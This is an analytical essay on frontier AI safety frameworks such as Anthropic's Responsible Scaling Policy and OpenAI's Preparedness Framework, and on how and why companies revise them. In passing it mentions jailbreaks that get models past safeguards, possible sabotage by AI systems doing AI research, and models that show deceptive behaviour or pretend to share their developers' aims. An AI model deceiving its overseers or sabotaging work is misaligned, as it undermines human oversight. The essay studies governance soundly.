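# The case for treating frontier AI safety frameworks as living documents

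## What is a frontier AI safety framework, and what does "living document" mean?

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it will find and manage catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The most capable models are called frontier models, and only a few companies build them, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Catastrophic risks include a small group building a biological weapon with a model's help, or an AI system breaking into well-defended computer networks without human guidance. Other company policies cover most everyday harms, such as biased answers and bad medical advice.

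The early frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model shows a stated capability, then stated safeguards will be in place. The developer makes the promise before any of its models has the capability. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what a company should do when they arrive, and the company adopts heavy safeguards only once a model requires them. The drawback is that someone has to describe in advance a capability that no model yet has, a test that would detect it, and safeguards that would contain it.

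### From threat to safeguard

Biological weapons make a good example, because Anthropic has followed this path all the way to safeguards that now run on its released models.

The path starts with a threat model, an account of who might do what with the system. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. The first is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, who wants to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. There are many such people, and much of what they lack is expertise. The second is a well-funded team that wants a new weapon that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Without AI, that team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few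 hundred leading specialists.

Each attacker has a matching capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanies the models, describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with basic training synthesise a known weapon, and a CB-2 model as one that could substitute for the rare expert.

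Developers assess a model by running evaluations, which are tests of what it can do or tends to do. The tests are proxies, because nobody can cause the real harm to see whether the model makes it possible. Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation, since a determined attacker will try to do the same. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to approximate the worst case by testing versions of a model with the safeguards off and with extra training for the particular misuse.

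According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written for regulators, some proxy tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not show that it has. OpenAI also treats a one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in the world. So if a weak model fails the proxy tests, the developer can stop there. If a strong model passes them, the developer has to bring in human experts, outside testers and other evidence before deciding whether it has reached the threshold.

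An assessment under a framework ends in a judgement by people. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) contains a typical one. Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 but not CB-2, largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it held its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", so some of that uncertainty carries over to the later judgement.

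This judgement determines the safeguards. For CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a set of required safeguards stricter than ASL-2. They include classifiers, which are separate AI programs that screen conversations for weapons-related material, with exemptions for vetted users such as legitimate researchers. Anthropic's own testers and paid outsiders look for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its restrictions. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Both classifiers and security controls are necessary, because a thief with the weights can run the model without any classifier. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had put on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

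Developers differ on when the safeguards must be ready. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, because OpenAI believes such a system could do severe harm before any customer uses it.

Any of these steps can be wrong even if the others are right. The developer may have imagined the wrong attacker, chosen a test that tracks textbook knowledge better than laboratory skill, set the threshold too low, or specified a defence that later proves useless or impossible to implement. The developer then has to decide whether to keep or change a miscalibrated commitment.

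### Origins and versions

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". "Scaling" means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. Under METR's proposal, a developer would state how much capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop until those protections improved. OpenAI still credits METR with introducing the idea.

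Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's. They say these documents became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

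| Document | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0: 19 September 2023 | 2.0: 15 October 2024; 2.1: 31 March 2025; 2.2: 14 May 2025; 3.0: 24 February 2026; 3.1: 2 April 2026; 3.2: 29 April 2026; 3.3: 26 May 2026; 3.4: 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta: 18 December 2023 | Second version: 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0: 17 May 2024 | Major versions 2.0: 4 February 2025; 3.0: 22 September 2025 |

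Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework was still current in mid-November 2026. Zinner (2026) used its definitions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article of 12 November, and found no entry on Anthropic's policy page later than an August risk report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still judging its newest model by the framework's existing Critical threshold.

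The number of versions is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy amended one footnote, while version 3.0 replaced the whole document and turned some of the strictest demands into recommendations to the industry. Five of Anthropic's nine versions date from a period of less than five months, between late February and early July 2026, and Anthropic described the first of the small updates as mostly clarification.

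### Three meanings of "living document"

OpenAI introduced its 2023 framework as "a living document that distills our latest learnings" about safe development, and it admitted that its estimates of the risk thresholds were "speculative" and would need refining. In April 2025 it wrote that the framework "remains a living document" and that it expected to keep updating it. Anthropic writes in its current policy (the RSP), "We have always intended for our RSP to be a living document." Anthropic (2026) repeated the phrase in April on the web page where it logs changes to the policy, and promised to record every further change both there and in the policy. In 2024, Google DeepMind similarly called its framework exploratory and said it expected the framework to evolve significantly.

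"Living document" can mean that the company may change the framework, that it must review the framework on a schedule, or that it must publish and justify each change. A company that accepts one of these has not necessarily accepted the others.

Permission to revise is the weakest commitment that "living document" can imply, since any company can rewrite its own voluntary policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board then approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The trust has no stated veto, and no regulator or outside auditor takes part. Calling the policy a living document does give readers notice that the text will change, so they cannot call a change a breach merely because the words are different.

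Readers may still feel misled, because the same documents also contained promises. The opening sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that people could easily get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". The text supported both readings. Readers who know that a document will change still don't know which parts may change.

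A duty to review on a schedule is more demanding, because a company that never reopens its text breaks it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's first policy included a commitment to update it regularly. Under version 2.1, Anthropic would reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards, rather than on a set date. In version 3.4, the company promises to update the policy "continually" but sets no date. That version does require Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and, about once a year, to commission an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. Neither duty requires anyone to ask whether a threshold is still appropriate. Without a timetable, revision can be slow. OpenAI described its first thresholds as speculative, but nearly 16 months passed before the second version.

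The duty to publish and justify revisions matters most to outsiders, who otherwise have nothing to judge them by. Anthropic's rule requires it to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences from the last version in a changelog. Anthropic customarily gives reasons too, though its rule does not require this, and their length varies a good deal. In version 2.2, it amended a footnote to remove sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model, from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It argued that the biological threat at that level comes from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. A year later, in version 3.3, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and gave one reason in the changelog, that the new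 wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

The web log is similarly uneven. Anthropic lists a redline, a marked-up comparison with the previous text, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for the two large rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0. Readers would have the most to compare in those two, though a line-by-line comparison of a wholly new document might not be much use. Anthropic published a separate explanation of its thinking for 3.0.

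### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have turned part of this custom into a duty. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of both SB 53 and the Code, and its chapter on changes shows how the company understands them.

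OpenAI must assess whether the framework is still adequate at least once every 12 months, counted from the dates on which the California law and the EU code took effect. The reasons OpenAI lists for an update include changes in the law, model capabilities and available safeguards, as well as incidents elsewhere in the industry and new industry practice. Under the EU code, if OpenAI finds that it has not adhered to the framework, it must also draft a remediation plan and carry it out.

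OpenAI must record every material change in a changelog with a justification, and publish both within 30 days of the update. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's about giving reasons but looser about timing. A company on a 30-day timetable could work under a new text for most of a month before the public saw it. The rule also covers only "material" changes, and because OpenAI's legal department oversees updates, the company itself first decides whether a change is large enough to need a public justification.

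OpenAI can still revise its framework. Its lawyers present material updates to a committee of its parent foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, but by OpenAI's account no regulator has to consent first. OpenAI also describes no rule that a new version must be as strict as the old one. The closest it comes is a commitment to keep the framework "state-of-the-art" and adequate for its purpose, which a company could in principle meet while dropping a particular safeguard.

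OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their better-known safety policies. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. It keeps the Preparedness Framework as a separate statement of its own approach, which can define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic addresses SB 53 and other statutes in compliance documents and reserves the Responsible Scaling Policy for the catastrophic risks it ranks highest. OpenAI's legal framework covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while Anthropic's voluntary policy covers existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. On the companies' own reading, the yearly review and the 30-day justification apply to the compliance documents. When either company rewrites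 its better-known policy, its obligations to the public are mostly the ones it set for itself in that policy.

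## What is the argument for revising early safety commitments?

Since the companies can rewrite their better-known policies largely as they please, the case for a rewrite depends on what it does for safety. Holden Karnofsky has made that case at greatest length. He worked with METR on the original idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. He is also married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her, as Karnofsky (2024) disclosed in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. His fullest statement is the February 2026 essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The essay does not list its premises, but the argument needs four:

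1. The drafters of 2023 could not know which evaluations, thresholds and safeguards would prove workable.
2. A miscalibrated commitment does harm for as long as it stands.
3. The company can tell a commitment that fits badly from one that is merely inconvenient.
4. Revising a badly fitting commitment costs less than keeping it.

If any of the four fails, the conclusion does not follow, though there may be other reasons to revise.

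### What the drafters could know

Well before version 3.0, Karnofsky was arguing that early commitments were based on limited knowledge. His September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, described work on these commitments as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the tests and safeguards then in favour could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning.

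Three months later, Karnofsky contrasted AI with industries that have settled methods. American nuclear regulators put numbers on the risk from a power plant, but they consider a short list of events that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. For AI-assisted weapons there were no dangerous models to study, no past incidents, no statistics and no proven safety programme to copy, so solid answers might not come until dangerous models existed. He therefore wanted companies to treat a commitment like an early version of a product, and to test it, find its faults and improve it. When Anthropic announced its first policy in 2023, it had called the commitments its "current best guess" and predicted that it would almost certainly have to correct course.

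The best evidence on this premise is what people said at the time. If informed outsiders predicted a failure before the company ran into it, the drafters could have known about it. That seems true of at least one demand. Anthropic's older policy implied that it would eventually have to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, writes in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had told people for years that this was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it came due. Karnofsky admits that he also thought it was out of reach if powerful AI came soon. He supported it anyway, hoping that people could first agree on what was desirable and work out the rest later. So one of the idea's originators had seen the flaw in this demand, and the premise does not apply to it.

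Karnofsky's change of mind about securing model weights also supports the premise. In the 2024 primer, he offered strong security for model weights as an example of a safeguard that would be useful even against risks nobody had yet imagined. By 2026 he was no longer sure it was the best part of security to prioritise, and he worried that it had drawn effort away from duller, more general protections. He is only one person, but he had thought about the question more than almost anyone, and he had picked the example because it seemed unlikely to be wrong.

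### How a badly fitting commitment does harm

Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if whoever wrote it foresaw the future well, but harder to do the right thing if they foresaw it badly. The less confident a company is that it can write a good commitment, the more it should worry about writing a rigid one.

Karnofsky does not use a formula, but a simple one shows where people disagree. Let *p* be the chance that the commitment still points to the right action when its trigger arrives. Let *B* be the harm it prevents in that case, and *C* the harm it does if it points the wrong way. A rigid commitment is then worth making only if

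*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a commitment has a 50% chance of being right (*p* = 0.5), making it rigid is worthwhile when the benefit if it is right (*B*) exceeds the harm if it is wrong (*C*). At *p* = 0.2, the benefit has to be more than four times the harm. Karnofsky's argument is mostly about *p*, which he thinks was lower than he assumed in 2023. Someone who distrusts AI companies can accept a low *p* and still want rigid commitments. *B* is large if a company under commercial pressure will probably do the wrong thing without restraint, and *C* is small if the worst result of a mistaken commitment is a delayed product.

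Karnofsky thinks *C* is larger than that, for several reasons. People who consider a demand unreasonable may ignore it or satisfy its letter while missing its purpose. He calls the latter "goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Much of the compliance work also falls on the employees who care most about safety, taking them away from work they consider more important. If a demand is burdensome enough and its benefit small enough, other people in the company may turn against safety measures in general.

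If a threshold is too low, harmless models set it off, and people pay less attention to the next alarm. If crossing it would be ruinously expensive, the company has a reason to test less thoroughly or to read an unclear result as a pass. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure at Anthropic.

Records of companies skipping or weakening tests because of what a bad result would trigger would support this premise, as would records of compliance keeping safety staff from more useful work. A company that met an ill-fitting demand with little effort, or built something valuable while trying to meet it, would count against it.

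Most of these harms occur only because the company responds badly to the commitment. The more evidence there is that companies game commitments they dislike, the less reason there is to trust them to decide which commitments to drop.

### Telling a bad fit from an inconvenience

From inside a company, a pointless safety commitment can look very similar to a good one. The pointless one costs money and frustrates the staff, but a good one will do the same when it stops a launch, and by then many people will have reasons to think it pointless.

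Karnofsky defends the revision mainly on its timing. He began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, a year before Anthropic adopted it, and he argues that a change at the last possible moment would have sent a much worse signal to other companies. This is a fair point, because a company that revises early has less at stake in the decision. But he also writes that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing the most demanding thresholds within about two years. Anthropic therefore revised its commitments before they came due, but knowing that they might soon.

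The industry's record gives some reason for suspicion. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments through 12 revisions. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If companies were simply learning, one might expect them to find commitments too lax about as often as too strict.

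That expectation may be wrong. Karnofsky says the early demands came from an abstract view of what would make risk low, with little attention to what a company could achieve. Drafts written that way would need loosening more often than tightening, even if everyone acted in good faith. The 75% figure also leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. In some revisions, weakenings were a minority of the changes to existing commitments, such as 38% when Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1.

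Zhu's figures on disclosure are harder to explain as companies learning. When companies published accounts of their changes, those accounts failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. A company that has found a mistake in its threshold has good reason to say so. Zhu does not infer a motive, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about the new measures than about the ones they replaced. AI models did much of the coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

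*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reached a related conclusion after following revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind. Some of the changes may have corrected poor calibration, but without changelogs or reasons, outsiders could hardly tell adaptation from weakening. The premise would be much easier to believe if a company wrote down in advance what result would show that a threshold was wrong, then published that result when it changed the threshold. It would also help if outside reviewers with the same evidence agreed, and if companies tightened commitments that turned out too lax. If a company loosens a commitment just before it would stop a launch, without any new finding to support the change, that is evidence against the premise.

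### What revising costs

In 2024, Karnofsky thought revision would be easy for companies, which could publish any number of new versions of a voluntary policy, while governments face another political fight each time they change a law. He complained that companies were revising too seldom, and suggested that critics focus less on the policies' lack of rigour and more on how often they improved.

By 2026, after what he calls a "very long and effortful process", he had rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise its policy at any time. He also says that if he had known how people would react to loosening, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version. This is a good argument for tolerating some revision, because companies that expect to be punished for every loosening will promise less to begin with.

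But much of the harm from revising a commitment falls on people who have no say in the decision. One commenter on the essay says that people relied on Anthropic's promise to pause when making career decisions. Karnofsky guesses that there is some truth in such claims but says he has seen few specifics. Another post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, raises the question of how much Anthropic benefited from people's reactions to its promises. If it did gain recruits or goodwill that way, it has already benefited, while the change hurts others. A company that considers only the harm to itself will underestimate the harm of revising its commitments.

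Revision may also remove a forcing function, a commitment that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. Karnofsky thinks the best ones are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner goes faster chasing a personal record than a world record. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of goals it does not treat as binding, and one of them offers an early test of whether such goals still get work done. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by its deadline of 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October.

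Anthropic's example shows that a company can meet a hard goal without threatening itself with a pause. But it covers only one goal, which Anthropic both chose and graded. It is also weak evidence about safeguards that a company does not know how to build, for which the old threat of delay mattered most. The premise would look weaker if safeguards slipped after a company loosened its commitments, or if other developers cited one company's revision as a reason for their own.

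### Two arguments that often travel with it

Companies rarely defend a revision on grounds of calibration alone, and often add that rivals are not making the same sacrifice. The 2024 primer suggested that early commitments could contain an "escape clause" letting a company stop following them if a developer without such commitments was close to building more capable models. Williams and Freund describe this collective action problem as Anthropic's main justification for version 3.0, whereas Karnofsky puts learning from design flaws first.

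The argument that a company shouldn't be bound by promises its rivals haven't made would justify dropping even a perfectly judged commitment, but it would no longer apply if every rival made the same promise. One way to tell it apart from the argument that early commitments were poorly calibrated is to ask whether the company would still want the change in that case. It would probably still want to replace a test that measures the wrong skill, but it might well keep a promise to pause.

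In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or significantly slow development on its own because of a policy like this. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Karnofsky's prediction could still hold, because a company can keep developing models without releasing them, but the pause weakens any broader claim that competition makes holding back impossible.

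The other companion argument is that the company cannot keep the promise. Anthropic made a version of it in February, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". But under an if-then commitment, a company that cannot build the safeguards in time can still keep its promise by delaying. Karnofsky accepts that pausing, perhaps for years, or something with a similar effect, was the only plausible way to reach that security in time. He thinks it would have been a bad idea, partly because others would not have slowed down too. The claim that the promise cannot be kept is therefore largely the argument about rivals again. The risk may also require a safeguard that nobody can build, in which case the threshold was right even though nobody can meet it.

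### Does a commitment have to bind?

The main objection to the argument is that a commitment is meant to bind a company when it would rather not be bound. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes: "That's not how commitments work." He imagines a website that promises never to share its users' private messages with anyone else, then uses a clause that lets it change its privacy policy and shares them. Few users would accept that the promise had only described the policy at the time.

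The objection is that the person who makes a promise and the person who has to keep it are in different positions. The person who has to keep it knows more about the technology but may have billions of dollars at stake, while the person who made it had little to lose by being strict. If the person who has to keep the promise can always overrule the one who made it, the promise restrains only companies that would have behaved well without it. This objection does not depend on the drafters having foreseen the future, and Habryka himself thought that some of Anthropic's security demands were unrealistic.

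*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, goes further and proposes that companies act as if they had written their commitments years ago. It imagines a 2020 commitment to pause if an AI system showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have now done these things or come close, so companies should pause. The example shows how warning signs can come to seem ordinary when they arrive one by one. It also shows why Karnofsky distrusts old triggers, because someone in 2020 could not have known whether such behaviour in a test would signal imminent danger or give researchers something useful to study. Other critics see this kind of ignorance as a reason for stricter commitments.

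Karnofsky replies that revision should be difficult but possible. He wants "some friction", though somewhat less than version 3.0 met, and he wants critics to judge each change on its merits without presuming that any loosening is bad. He also rejects the idea that revisions should stay small. When a commenter objected that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, not to drop its if-then commitments altogether, he answered that people should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically. In an October reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, according to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

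This reply defeats the objection in its absolute form, since hardly anyone wants a company to keep running a useless test because it once promised to. It is weaker against the worry about motives. Friction helps only if it slows self-serving changes more than genuine corrections, and internal effort and public annoyance slow both. Critics could create that difference by judging each change on its merits, but they cannot judge changes they have not noticed, and by Zhu's count companies leave most weakenings at least partly unidentified. Zhu proposes a law requiring companies to list every material change to their commitments and state whether each one strengthens or weakens them, which would at least make possible the kind of scrutiny Karnofsky asks for.

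## What went wrong when developers first applied their policies?

Real cases make it easier to judge whether a company can tell a badly fitting commitment from an inconvenient one. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all applied their policies to real models and then rewrote the policies. They ran into three kinds of problem. In a drafting fault, the text is ambiguous or requires something that serves no purpose. In a measurement fault, the requirement makes sense but nobody knows how to check whether it has been met. In a failure to comply, the requirement is clear and achievable, but the company doesn't meet it. Drafting and measurement faults are good reasons to revise a policy. After a failure to comply, the company needs to change what it does, and revising the policy can make the failure harder to see.

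### Anthropic's review of its first year

In October 2024, Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy along with a review of how well it had followed version 1.0. The review listed four places where the company had not fully met the letter of the requirements.

The smallest problem was a missed deadline. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to test its models every three months, or sooner if "effective compute" rose fourfold. Effective compute combines raw computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days late and explained that its staff had used the time to improve their elicitation. The new policy clarified how to count the interval and doubled it to six months.

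A three-day delay is a weak reason to double the testing interval. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives a better one, which is that testing every three months had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. That is a plausible flaw in the rule, and only the people running the tests were likely to notice it. The drawback of the longer interval is that techniques for getting more out of an existing model can now accumulate for twice as long before anyone has to test it again.

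The second shortfall concerned autonomy, a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human help. Version 1.0 included placeholder test tasks. Anthropic replaced them with tasks it considered a better measure of the same benchmark, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours. On one reading of the policy, Anthropic should have updated the text as well. This was mainly a drafting fault, because any policy that names a test needs a procedure for replacing it.

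Anthropic changed its policy much more than the problem required. It stopped naming tests in advance and instead required itself to argue, with evidence, that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. But it could have kept a public list of tests and logged each substitution. Without a list, outsiders have less to check its testing against.

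Third, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers ask the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, in which they let it try several times and keep the best answer. If a model completes a dangerous step on one attempt in ten, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, while an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Anthropic had recorded the gap in an internal report, thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and began tracking such gaps. Omitting these techniques is the clearest failure to comply of the four, since they were neither new nor difficult.

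The last shortfall concerned a safety margin. Anthropic had meant its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of a threshold. Because it tested at every fourfold increase, a model that passed one round should not have been able to reach the threshold before the next. But Anthropic could not reliably predict what a model could do after a sixfold increase, so it could not reliably check the margin. In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the margin at all, and it relied on past results and rough predictions. It replaced the sixfold figure with informal forecasts, and said that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for a precise figure.

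Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its own compliance better. No outsider had confirmed the judgement. As late as May 2025, Anthropic noted that no third party had yet reviewed compliance with a responsible scaling policy.

The new policy was looser in some ways, but it required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. Uncertainty therefore counted against the company, which partly made up for the lost numbers. The rule also left more to the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether the evidence was good enough.

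### Which insiders does ASL-3 security cover?

Anthropic's next revision to draw criticism came much closer to a deadline. Before May 2025, the only insiders that Anthropic had explicitly excluded from its ASL-3 security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning, roughly, employees under the control of a foreign government. On 14 May it excluded all "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic kept its promise of strong controls against employees without such access.

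Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected the next day in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025). He welcomed the new protections but complained that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its requirements just before it had to meet them. He also pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees could get this kind of access.

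"Quietly" is only half fair, because Anthropic listed the change on its website and gave reasons in the policy. It argued that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to give many people access to an unguarded model. It also wrote that few employees were in a position to steal one, and that its concern about AI systems doing AI research was sabotage by the systems themselves, which requires no theft.

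This reasoning works less well for a thief who publishes the model than for one who keeps it, since after a single leak anyone with the hardware could run the model without safeguards. The new boundary is also odd because ASL-3 security must stop criminal gangs, but on a plain reading Anthropic doesn't have to stop a gang that bribes an engineer with access to the weights.

Oliver Habryka, the LessWrong critic, found a further ambiguity. Anthropic stores its weights on other companies' computers and had promised to protect them against corporate espionage teams. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a November 2025 post, he argued that the promise must therefore cover espionage by the cloud providers themselves, and that Anthropic probably could not keep it. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the May change had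 dealt with the concern. That answer makes sense only if a cloud provider's staff count as Anthropic's insiders, and nobody Habryka consulted had read "insiders" that way. Habryka criticised the promise but did not try to show that Anthropic's actual defences were too weak.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic could have met the old wording on 22 May. If it could have, it was correcting a drafting fault, and if not, it changed the text to avoid a failure to comply. The timing fits both explanations, since engineers learn what a security standard requires by building it, and they finish building it just before it takes effect.

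The release of Opus 4 also drew attention to Anthropic's earlier promise to define its evaluations for ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it developed ASL-3 models. Anthropic had dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining in the policy's changelog that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Its website summary of the update mentioned a new promise to reconsider the thresholds but not the dropped one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the change in May. The newsletter at first overlooked the explanation and later added a clarification. By May, the policy described the capabilities that would call for ASL-4, but Anthropic had left most details of the safeguards to a future update.

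### Why OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium"

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. They would score it with and without safeguards, and OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped the Low and Medium levels and kept only High and Critical. OpenAI explained in the change log that Low and Medium "were not operationally involved" in the work. A model that moved from Low to Medium triggered no new safeguards. But Medium had also been the highest level at which OpenAI could release a model, so the company needed a new release rule. It may now release a High model once the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

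The old ceiling was too easy to meet because of a serious measurement fault, which OpenAI acknowledged. To score a model with safeguards, testers would ask it the same dangerous questions again. A model trained to refuse would score well, even if a user with a jailbreak could still get the answers. The 2025 change log calls this approach "flawed", and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a generally hostile forum post, calls it "totally inadequate". OpenAI replaced it with a procedure in which staff identify each way the harm could come about, choose safeguards against it, and decide how to measure whether they work.

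Press coverage overstated the change to OpenAI's framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, and would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. But the old limit applied to the risk score after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a highly capable model if its safeguards reduced the risk enough. The new clause about rivals lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires, but only if it announces the adjustment, judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

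Critics had better grounds to complain about what OpenAI removed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Goldman and Kahn, wrote on X that OpenAI was reducing its safety commitments, and criticised it for no longer requiring tests on fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular misuse. He was still glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework. The new text says testers should do such training in some cases, such as when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* contains the more damaging claim that OpenAI had ignored the fine-tuning requirement while it was in force.

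The post makes the same charge about audits. In 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. In 2025, it promised outside testing only when it judges that a release warrants it and when such testing is available. The post calls the 2025 promise "weaker but more honest". The end of the audit promise is not among the 12 key changes listed in OpenAI's change log. If the charge is right, OpenAI removed two promises that it had failed to keep, without telling readers about the failures. But the evidence is one critic's account, and the change log does not address whether OpenAI kept its promises.

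OpenAI also gave less priority to its yearly safety drills, arguing that continuous attempts to break its safeguards would work better. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of areas for research because much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so researchers outside government cannot fully study or measure the danger.

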